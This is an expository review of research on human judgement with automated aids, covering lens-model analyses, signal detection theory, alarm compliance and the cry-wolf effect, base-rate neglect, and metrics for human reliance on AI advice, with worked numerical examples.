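*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, pooled results from 249 task environments in 86 papers. Average achievement, the correlation between people's judgements and the truth, was 0.56. The judgements therefore accounted for less than a third of the variance in the truth, although Karelaia and Hogarth describe this level of achievement as fairly high.

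In a working version of the paper, which covered a slightly different set of 259 environments, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) report averages of 0.81 for knowledge, 0.79 for predictability and 0.80 for consistency. The residual correlation averaged only 0.05. So the limited predictive value of the cues reduced people's accuracy about as much as their inconsistency or their weighting of the cues did.

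Knowledge was lower in tasks with more than three cues, at 0.71 compared with 0.88 in simpler ones. In these harder tasks, people who had to work out the cue values themselves weighted the cues better than people who were given the values (0.80 compared with 0.67), but they were less consistent (0.75 compared with 0.83). A display that supplies ready-made values may involve a similar trade-off, but this comparison is between different studies, which also differed in subject matter and participants.

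Experts were not significantly more accurate than novices, but they were somewhat more consistent once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences in how predictable the tasks were. Experts and novices mostly judged different things, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise is worth little. The experts' residual correlation was also much higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.03 for novices, perhaps because they used evidence that the researchers had left out of their models.

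People may also become less consistent when a task is less predictable. Dhami and Mumpower cite experiments in which this happened, perhaps because noisy feedback led people to keep changing their approach. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, consistency was unrelated to predictability in laboratory studies but correlated with it at 0.52 in field studies. If the field correlation is causal, poor cues reduce professionals' accuracy in two ways, by lowering the limit on it and by making their judgements less consistent.

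These averages have some weaknesses. Most of the data came from laboratory tasks, many with only two or three unrelated cues. Few papers reported results for individuals, so the researchers had to use group averages. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which analysed 31 studies with 1,151 people, criticises earlier meta-analyses for not correcting properly for measurement error and other artefacts. Random errors in measuring the truth make people look less accurate than they are.

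### Which feedback helps

Karelaia and Hogarth found that training improved people's judgement when it told them how the cues relate to the truth (task information). After allowing for how well people started out and for features of the task, they found no evidence that it helped to give people the right answer after each case (outcome feedback) or to tell them how they were weighting the cues.

Outcome feedback probably fails because a good judgement can still turn out wrong. Suppose the sonar operator weights the cues perfectly, but her estimate is 8 kilometres off because a ship happens to have a noisy engine. If she responds by giving loudness less weight, she makes her next estimates worse. She would have to keep track of many cases to separate her own errors from bad luck.

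The raw averages show a smaller advantage for task information than the conclusion might suggest. Karelaia and Hogarth measured improvement as the change in the product of knowledge and consistency, the part of achievement that depends on the person. This product rose by 0.35 with task information and by 0.28 with no feedback. The groups had different starting points, so the case for task information rests mainly on the statistical adjustment and on direct comparisons in individual experiments. In a 1965 experiment, Todd and Hammond gave some participants a summary of how well each cue predicted the answer, how they had used it and how accurate they had been. Dhami and Mumpower report that these participants achieved significantly more than those who were told only the outcomes.

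### Replacing people with a model of themselves

If the sonar operator were perfectly consistent, her achievement would be 0.72. A computer could reach that figure by applying her average weights to every case. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it is a very simple kind of automation, because the software uses only what the operator already believed about ships.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, linear models of people's judgements would have an average achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. So people lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from knowledge the linear model left out. The models' advantage was smaller for people with more expertise and where people had to find the cue values themselves. It may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the estimates came from the cases used to fit the models rather than from new cases.

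A decision aid can improve on bootstrapping in two ways. It can weight the cues better than the operator does, which improves knowledge as well as consistency. It can also use information that isn't on the display, which raises the limit that the displayed cues set on accuracy. An aid that only adds up the cues the operator already has can't raise this limit, so if the readings are poor, the operator and the aid may agree closely and both be wrong.

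Software can make people's judgements more consistent without making the judgement for them. In *A conceptual framework to guide the design and evaluation of human interaction*, Baumgart tested different levels of support on two tasks: judging the probability of a conflict between aircraft and the quality of care for patients with high blood pressure. In both, people were more accurate when the display helped them understand what the cues meant than when it only helped them perceive them. Most of the difference came from consistency and little from knowledge. In the blood pressure task, judgements were also more reliable across people with either of these displays than when the software gave its own assessment, presumably because people differed in how much weight they gave that assessment.

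### Judging alongside an automated judge

When people see an automated aid's judgement, they may change their own. In *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett (2008) developed a three-phase method for measuring this. In the first phase, people practise making judgements without the automation. In the second, they make a judgement, see the automation's and then give a final one. In the third, they make their own judgement and predict the automation's.

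Suppose an air traffic controller puts the chance of a conflict between two aircraft at 40%, the automation puts it at 80%, and she settles on 65%. One such case shows little, but the method gives several measures when applied to many cases.

- Conflict is how far people's initial judgements differ from the automation's.
- Compromise is how much closer their final judgements are to the automation's than their initial ones were.
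- Adaptation is how far their own judgements come to resemble the automation's over time.
- Predictive accuracy is how well their predictions match the automation's actual judgements.

A person's predictions of the automation's judgements also show how much agreement she expects. *Human–Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2009) compares assumed similarity, the correlation between her own judgements and her predictions of the automation's, with actual similarity, the correlation between her judgements and the automation's. If assumed similarity is 0.9 and actual similarity is 0.6, she thinks the automation's judgements match hers much more closely than they do. The lens model equation works for any two judges who use the same cues, so researchers can also use it to find out whether the judges disagree because they weight the cues differently or because one of them is inconsistent.

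The experiment used a simplified air traffic task and varied between participants whether the sensor data were noisy during training and whether the display showed information about the automation's strategy. The display affected both conflict and compromise. Participants learned from the automation over time, and those who were more accurate on their own were also better at predicting the automation.

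In *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, a first report on the method, Bass and Pritchett (2002) found that people compromised with the automation more over time. Men were more accurate than women before seeing the automation's judgements, but the difference disappeared afterwards. People also tended to think their judgements were closer to the automation's than they actually were. This could be a problem if the automation starts to fail, because people who think its judgements match their own have less reason to look for cases where the two differ.

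A person who moves towards an aid that is less accurate than she is will usually become less accurate herself, so more compromise isn't always better. The method therefore measures how accurate the person and the aid each are, as well as how far one gives way to the other. Measures of how much weight people give to advice can't show on their own whether taking the advice made people more accurate.

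### Lens models of people and AI

*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens model to AI. In the experiment, people judged whether a human figure was a security threat. They could see some cues themselves, while a human or AI partner reported others from sensors. They had learned beforehand how strongly each cue indicated a threat. Participants weighted the cues fairly well overall, but gave some too little weight when they came from the partner. For example, signs of aggression counted for less if the partner reported them than if participants saw them. The finding covers partners in general, so it isn't evidence of distrust of AI in particular. People may find a cue more convincing when they can see it.

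Researchers can also apply the equation to the AI's own judgements. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied it to language models that judged whether short chat messages came from a person or an AI. Their knowledge scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.26 in one version of Google's Gemma 3 and raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Alibaba's Qwen3.

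The analysis also found that several of the post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, although both were more common in the human messages in these chats. In a larger version of Gemma 3, the correlation between word length and a verdict of "AI" rose from −0.04 before post-training to 0.24 after it. A user who saw only the verdicts might learn that the model was often wrong, but not which verdicts to doubt.

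Judgements often have no correct answer to compare them with, as when an AI system has to apply an organisation's priorities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) therefore uses the lens model to compare how language models and organisations weight the same cues. This can show whether a system follows the organisation's policy, but a system that follows it perfectly will also repeat any mistakes in it.

### When the numbers mislead

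The usual equation assumes that weighted sums describe people's judgements well. Suppose the sonar operator always judges a ship to be close if its bearing changes fast, and otherwise goes by loudness. She would give the same answer to the same readings every time, but her consistency score would be below 1 because no weighted sum reproduces her rule exactly. Researchers can check for this by repeating some cases. In a study of British judges' bail decisions, for example, seven of the 41 cases were duplicates. If people answer repeated cases the same way but a weighted sum fits their judgements poorly, the low score comes from the equation rather than from inconsistent judgement.

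Even if a linear model fits people's judgements well, that doesn't prove they add up cues in their heads. Dhami and Mumpower note that simple rules based on a single cue can also predict judgements well, and they quote Hammond's admission that he had overemphasised regression. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticises the regression approach for studying how accurate judgements are but neglecting the process behind them, and proposes a model that focuses more on that process. A linear model may be good enough to show a designer that people neglect a cue, but it is weaker evidence of how they think.

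The analyst also chooses what counts as a cue and as the truth. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of a study in which physicians assessed the severity of a cancer from biopsy slides, and the researcher compared their judgements with how long the patients lived. Survival also depends on treatment and other illnesses, so a physician could judge the slides perfectly and still have low achievement.

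Even when the regression includes the right cues, a low weight can have more than one cause. If the operator's estimates don't vary with the high-pitched sound, she may think it is irrelevant, or she may never have looked at that part of the display. The regression gives the same result in both cases, although the first is a problem of judgement and the second a problem of attention.

The analysis also needs a lot of data. People in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled made an average of 88 judgements each. Collecting that many is easy for routine readings but may be impossible for rare events such as engine fires. Both the equation and the skill score also treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, even when one is much more dangerous than the other. For a submarine, for example, thinking that a close ship is far away is much more dangerous than the reverse.

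The choice of measure can change which effects are significant, as Bass and Rudra (2002) found in *Comparing three methods of measuring human judgment performance*. They tested the effects of sensor noise, experience and gender in one air traffic experiment, using three methods: a lens-model approach; signal detection theory, which treats each judgement as a yes or no; and a "fuzzy" version of signal detection theory that allows for degrees in between.

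## How do alarms change what people detect and how readily they respond?

The lens model suits estimates on a scale, such as the distance to a ship. Most alarms report only whether something is wrong, and the person who hears one often has to answer yes or no too. Researchers analyse such answers with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s. It provides separate measures of how well people can tell dangerous cases from safe ones and how readily they call a case dangerous.

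### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an airport screener looks for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Bags with weapons look more suspicious to her on average, but some harmless bags look worse than some dangerous ones. Signal detection theory assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless bags and another, with a higher average, for bags with weapons. She stops every bag that looks more suspicious than a certain threshold, called her criterion. Stopping a bag with a weapon is a hit, and stopping a harmless one is a false alarm.

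Her sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. (In medicine, sensitivity means the hit rate alone.) Researchers calculate d′ and the criterion, c, from her two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the screener catches 77% of the weapons and stops 23% of the harmless bags, her d′ is 0.74 − (−0.74) = 1.48 and her c is 0. If she becomes more reluctant to stop bags, the rates might fall to 60% and 11%. Her d′ is then 0.25 − (−1.23) = 1.48, as before, but her c rises to 0.49. The mammography readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have changed only their criterion when they worked with AI.

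### The alarm as a second detector

An alarm has its own sensitivity and criterion. In 1985, Sorkin and Woods analysed an alarm and its operator as two detectors, with the operator deciding after the alarm has sounded or stayed silent. An ideal operator lowers her criterion when the alarm sounds and raises it when the alarm stays silent.

Suppose the screener has a d′ of 1.5 and gets an automatic alarm with a d′ of 2.0, which sounds for 84% of bags with weapons and 16% of harmless ones. To keep the sums simple, half of all bags contain a weapon, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a weapon is 84%. By the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, her ideal criterion is then

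c = ln(0.16/0.84)/1.5 = −1.11

When the alarm stays silent, her criterion is +1.11. With these criteria, she stops 97% of the weapons that set off the alarm and 36% of those that don't, so her overall hit rate is 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.36 = 87%. Her false alarm rate is 13%, which gives a combined d′ of about 2.3.

The screener and alarm could do better together if the alarm showed how strong its evidence was. If every bag is plotted with the screener's suspicion on one axis and the alarm's evidence on the other, the harmless and dangerous bags form two clouds whose centres are 1.5 apart in one direction and 2.0 in the other. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the centres is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. This is the best d′ the two can reach together, and it falls to about 2.3 if the alarm gives only a yes or no.

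Both figures depend on the person and the alarm making independent errors. If they work from the same blurred images, they will often misjudge the same bags, and the alarm will help less.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a yes-or-no alarm can improve detection, depending on how sensitive the person and the alarm each are. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 could together reach about 1.3. But a person with a d′ of 1 gains almost nothing from an alarm with a d′ of 0.5 (1.08 together) and adds almost nothing to an alarm with a d′ of 2 (2.06 together). When one is much better than the other, combining them well improves detection only slightly, while combining them badly can make it much worse.

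### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how well people combine their own judgement with advice from an automated aid. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, 100 times alone and 100 times with the aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number rating the strength of its evidence.

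The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. Bartlett and McCarley compared the result with what seven strategies would have achieved.

| Strategy | d′ compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Weight both sets of evidence by how accurate each source is | 1.00 higher |
| Weight both sets of evidence equally | 0.92 higher |
| Shift the criterion ideally after each yes or no from the aid | 0.69 higher |
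| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid thinks so | 0.46 higher |
| Leave every decision to the more accurate of the two | 0.29 higher |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of images | 0.11 higher (could be chance) |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 0.27 lower |

Most people would have done better by copying the aid every time. They also seem to have ignored the number showing how strong the aid's evidence was, since they improved no more with that number than without it.

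The most likely reason for the shortfall is that people shifted their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have (to −0.54 and 0.60, when the ideal was −1.19 and 1.19). Earlier research had also found that people adjusted too little to how common signals were or how serious the consequences of each mistake were. However, the data fitted equally well with each person deferring to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of how confident they were. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't vary how clear the images were.

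*Leaving money on the table* (2025) found a similar shortfall among 127 people, largest when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also found that people used an aid very inefficiently. People come closer to ideal use when the aid is poor, but according to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), this is only because the ideal is then to ignore the aid.

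These results may differ from those of the complacency research, in which people accepted wrong diagnoses without checking them, because the evidence was easier to check. In the colour task, everyone could see the evidence and had nothing else to do, whereas people in the AutoCAMS experiments had to open each reading while doing other work. People may give an aid too little weight when they have already seen the evidence, and too much when looking at it takes effort. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 experiment in which people listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue. They mostly gave the cue too little weight. When it was highly accurate, though, they seemed to listen less carefully, even though the sound was still the better guide.

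### Complying with alarms and relying on their silence

The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of using an alarm. Compliance is acting as if there is a danger when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is not acting while it is silent. An ideal user's compliance depends on the proportion of alarms that are true (the alarm's positive predictive value), and their reliance depends on the proportion of silences that are safe (its negative predictive value). False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

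Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had an aid that was right in 60% of the 80 trials. Its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another, and the students knew which kind to expect.

The misses did not reduce compliance, since the group with misses responded to every true alarm. But the false alarms seem to have reduced both behaviours. In trials when the alarm stayed silent, the false-alarm group was worse at keeping the target in place than students with a perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. False alarms also impaired detection more than misses did. Students without an aid had a d′ of 3.03, compared with 2.61 for the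 group with misses and 2.04 for the group with false alarms.

But the false-alarm group may have had a good reason to watch the gauge. Their alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the acceptable range on the gauge changed every time. Even someone who fully trusted that no alarm meant no problem would have been sensible to work out the range before the alarm sounded.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, used aids that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The researchers measured compliance by how much a red cue lowered the criterion, compared with images that had no cue, and reliance by how much a green cue raised it.

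People relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct, but not at all when only 75% were, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. Making green cues less accurate had no significant effect on compliance with red cues, but there were only about 15 people in each group, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

Not every study finds that false alarms reduce both people's readiness to respond to alarms and their reliance on silence. In an experiment with 125 people, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that participants adapted separately to the accuracy of alarms and the accuracy of silences. Distinguishing the two behaviours is still useful, because misses mostly affect reliance on silence. But a designer who accepts more false alarms to avoid misses can't count on people relaxing while the alarm is silent.

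### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the cases were dangerous in the experiments by Dixon and colleagues and by Wiczorek and colleagues. In real work, danger is usually rare, and even a good alarm will then be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, and an alarm detects 90% of these but also sounds for 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 cases:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent |
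|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous cases | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 safe cases | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true. When there is no alarm, the case is safe 99.9% of the time. The alarm is a good detector, with a d′ of 2.9, but safe cases outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a small share of the safe cases produces most of the alarms.

A designer could set the alarm to sound less readily. For half of the alarms to be true at the same d′, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. The hit rate would then fall to about 68%, so the alarm would miss about 32 of the 100 dangerous cases instead of 10.

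People often misjudge how many alarms are true because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the danger is. Many physicians, for example, confuse the share of cancers that a test detects with the chance that a patient who tests positive has cancer. Schuler describes a 1998 experiment in which 48 physicians worked out this chance correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given counts of people, as in the table above.

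### The cry-wolf effect

People who hear many false alarms may stop responding to true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This loss of compliance is a mistake only if it goes further than the stakes justify. With the alarm in the table, responding to all 585 alarms means 5.5 needless responses for every danger caught. A user with no other evidence should ignore the alarm if missing a danger is only twice as bad as a needless response, but should respond every time if missing one is 100 times as bad.

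How readily people respond to unreliable alarms seems to depend heavily on whether they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When most alarms were false, people ignored many of them if they couldn't check, but far fewer if they could, even when checking took more effort. They began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. This is a concern for real control rooms, where several alarms may sound just when operators are busiest.

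In Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies, the rate at which people followed alarms without checking them rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of true alarms. People checked more when fewer alarms were true, so low accuracy can make them verify alarms instead of ignoring them, although checking takes time from other work.

Other studies suggest that false alarms do less harm than the cry-wolf effect implies. In a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey, a few misses sharply reduced people's reliance on silence, but compliance fell only after a much larger drop in the share of true alarms. In a 2007 study by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots watching for conflicts between aircraft performed better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. One possible reason Dixon and colleagues found otherwise is that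 their gauge was deliberately hard to read, so each false alarm took a lot of effort to dismiss.

### How reliable does an aid need to be?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that aids stop helping when they are right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe their method in *Separation Management*. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each as positive if the aid helped significantly, negative if it did significant harm and zero otherwise. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

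Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the negative effects came from two studies of similar tasks by one research group, including the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, the line would have had no crossing point to estimate. There were clear exceptions, such as a visual search experiment in which an aid that was right only 67% of the time helped a great deal.

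A later experiment in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* is consistent with a threshold in this region. Aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's performance, but one that was 60% reliable did not.

But there is little reason to expect a single threshold for every task. An ideal user would never do worse with an aid, because she could ignore it. Any harm therefore comes from how people use the aid or from the extra work it creates. How much an aid can help also depends on how good the person already is. An unbiased aid that is right 70% of the time has a d′ of about 1.05. It could be valuable to someone with a d′ of 1, but the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of 3 without help.

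The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure when danger is rare. The alarm in the table above is right in 95% of cases, although 85% of its alarms are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99% of cases. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts. The software scored well above the 65% threshold if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and well below it if they counted none.

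### Base rates and AI advice

An AI system can have the wrong base rates too. If most of the patients in its training data had one disease, an example of class imbalance, it will tend to diagnose that disease too often. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied how class imbalance affects people who may neglect base rates themselves.

In an online experiment, 46 people in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten nonspecific symptoms. Participants read in the instructions that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They gave a first answer, saw an AI tool's diagnosis and could then change their answer. They did this for 60 patients with a tool trained on equal numbers of each disease, and for 60 with a tool whose training data was 90% dengue. The researchers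 chose the cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

Participants made less use of correct advice from the unbalanced tool. Their average score for switching to correct advice after a wrong first answer was 0.12, compared with 0.55 for the balanced tool. Yet the unbalanced tool, which was biased towards dengue, doubled the odds that they chose dengue over a cold after seeing its advice, compared with the balanced tool. As participants worked through its cases, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice for each patient. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the tool's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

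The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the advice changed people's answers. Von Felten and colleagues say participants showed little base-rate neglect for dengue at the start, because they chose it less often than a cold. But the fitted odds were 0.63, or 63 dengue answers for every 100 cold answers. With only six locally acquired dengue cases reported in Europe, that is already severe neglect, so the experiment can't show how biased advice affects people who use base rates well.

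Participants may also have drifted towards dengue because they saw the medical tool diagnose it in patient after patient and concluded that it was common among these patients. That inference would be reasonable if the tool's training data came from a similar group, and participants didn't know that the data was mostly dengue cases.

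## How can we tell whether someone relied on advice when they should have?

Von Felten and colleagues could see how the dengue-heavy tool changed people's answers because participants answered both before and after seeing its advice. With only the final answers, they could not have told whether a participant who matched the tool's dengue diagnosis had followed its advice or would have chosen dengue anyway.

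In what psychologists who study advice call the judge-advisor design, the judge is the person responsible for the decision. She makes an initial judgement, receives advice from a person or a machine, and then makes a final judgement. The change between her two judgements shows how the advice affected her, but not whether she was right to change.

### Weight of advice

When the judgements are numbers, researchers can measure how far the person moved towards the advice:

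weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|

The air traffic controller in the earlier example moved from 40% to 65% after seeing the automation's estimate of 80%. She moved 25 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the automation's, so her weight of advice is 25/40, or about 0.63. The score is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, inverts the fraction in its appendix, which would give the controller a score of 1.6.

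Her score would be 0.63 whether or not the advice was good. If the true chance of a conflict was 70%, she cut her error from 30 percentage points to 5, but if it was 30%, she increased her error from 10 points to 35.

### Agreement and switching

Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture, sees an AI system's answer and then decides again.

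- In 60 cases, she and the AI are both right at first.
- In 10 cases, both are wrong.
- In 20 cases, only the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 15 of them.
- In 10 cases, only she is right, and she keeps her answer in 4 of them.

She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Her initial answers are right in 70% of cases and the AI's in 80%. Her final answers are right in 60 + 15 + 4 = 79% of cases.

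Eight of the 22 experiments in the review reported the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. The doctor's agreement fraction is 91%. Eight reported the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. The doctor switched in 21 of 30 disagreements, or 70%.

Her agreement fraction of 91% and switch fraction of 70% don't show whether she switched in the right cases. With the same 21 switches, she could have adopted all 20 of the AI's correct answers and one wrong one, for a final accuracy of 89%, or all 10 wrong answers and 11 correct ones, for a final accuracy of 71%. Both fractions would be the same in either case.

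Final accuracy reflects whether someone relied on advice when they should have, but it also depends on how accurate the person and the AI were to begin with, and on luck. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) calculated how often someone who can't tell good advice from bad would beat the AI by chance. If the AI is right in 7 of 10 cases, a person who accepts its answer in 7 cases picked at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI alone. Longer tests don't always remove the problem. If the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases and the person accepts 95 of its answers at random, the chance is about 31%.

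### Eight combinations and three ways to score them

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis compare three ways to score them.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Doctor's cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
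| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 4 |
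| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

In the traditional view, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and everything else is appropriate, regardless of the person's initial answer. The AI was wrong in 20 of the doctor's cases and her final answer matched it in 16, so by this definition she over-relied in 80% of those 20 cases. But in 10 of the 16, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice.

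The appropriateness view, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. If the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. By this measure, the doctor over-relied in 6 of 10 cases, or 60%. But leaving out these cases misses the harm that agreement can do. A doctor who doubts her own wrong answer might have looked again if the AI hadn't confirmed it.

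Federico Cabitza and his colleagues proposed the dominance view, also in 2023. It classifies all eight combinations by whether the technology's influence on the decision was beneficial or detrimental. Its labels can confuse readers who know the other two, since a switch from a wrong answer to a right one is labelled "beneficial over-reliance".

Ten of the 22 experiments took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The review's appendix defines over-reliance as wrong switches divided by all initial disagreements, which for the doctor is 6/30, or 20%. Her rate of over-reliance is therefore 80%, 60% or 20%, depending on the definition, so a reader who compares rates across experiments needs to check what each team divided by.

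### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first

The doctor's RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75, and her RSR is 4/10 = 0.40. Von Felten and colleagues' scores of 0.12 and 0.55 for switching to correct advice were average RAIRs.

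Neither ratio means much without the other, because a person who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never does has the reverse. We can treat accepting advice as a detection task, like the screener's search for weapons. When the doctor and the AI disagreed, she accepted correct advice 75% of the time (her hit rate) and wrong advice 60% of the time (her false alarm rate). Her d′ was therefore only 0.42, meaning she was fairly willing to switch but poor at telling when she should.

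The same comparison suggests a different reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Without explanations, the RSR was 71.9%, so people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The RAIR was 29.6%, so they gave up a wrong answer for correct advice only slightly more often. People seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

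Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. They accepted correct advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they may have been somewhat better at telling the two apart. The rise in acceptance of correct advice (RAIR) was only just significant (p = 0.05).

Both ratios can rest on very few cases. The doctor's RSR comes from 10 of her 100 X-rays, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. In the hotel experiment, each person judged 16 reviews, and perhaps four of those were ones the person got right and the AI got wrong.

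Researchers can pool everyone's cases to get a larger sample, but then people who make more initial mistakes count for more in the RAIR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) give the example of one person who makes a single mistake that the AI could have corrected and sticks to it, and another who makes two and corrects both. Pooling gives a RAIR of 2/3, although the average of their individual ratios is 1/2. However, a person who never disagrees with the AI has a ratio of 0/0, which can't be averaged. Casolin and colleagues used 50% as the ratio in such cases.

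Casolin and colleagues had 274 people identify birds in photographs with an AI's help. The average RSR was 89% when the AI gave only its answer and 73% when it also showed similar birds with the important features highlighted. The RAIR was higher with this explanation (50% compared with 41%), but they found no good evidence that any of their explanations improved reliance. If they had reported only the RAIR, the explanation might have looked helpful.

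The dominance view uses odds ratios instead. The first ratio divides the odds of wrongly sticking to an answer by the odds of rightly switching. The doctor scores (5/95)/(15/85) = 0.30, and a score below 1 means that the AI mostly corrected her mistakes. The second ratio divides the odds of wrongly switching by the odds of rightly sticking. She scores (6/94)/(4/96) = 1.53, and a score above 1 means that the AI mostly overturned her correct answers.

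Casolin and colleagues argue that these odds ratios measure the same effects as RAIR and RSR, which is nearly true. A RAIR above 0.5 always goes with an odds ratio below 1, but the exact odds ratio also depends on the total number of cases, including those in which the person and the AI agreed. RAIR and RSR are easier to interpret, and they don't change if a researcher adds easy cases that everyone gets right.

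### Why a reasonable person may follow wrong advice

All of these measures judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the doctor can't know when she decides. Suppose the image was clear in 20 of her 30 disagreements with the AI, and the AI was right in 17 of those. In the other 10, a plaster cast hid part of the bone, and the AI was right in only 3.

If she knew this and had no other way to tell which answer was right, she would do best to follow the AI whenever the image was clear and her own judgement whenever there was a cast. She would then accept wrong advice three times and reject correct advice three times. Her RAIR would be 17/20 = 0.85 and her RSR 7/10 = 0.70, although she couldn't have chosen better with the information she had.

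Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI's errors have no pattern that a person could detect, she should always follow either her own judgement or the AI's advice, whichever is more accurate on average. If the AI is more accurate, the best policy gives her an RSR of 0, the worst possible score.

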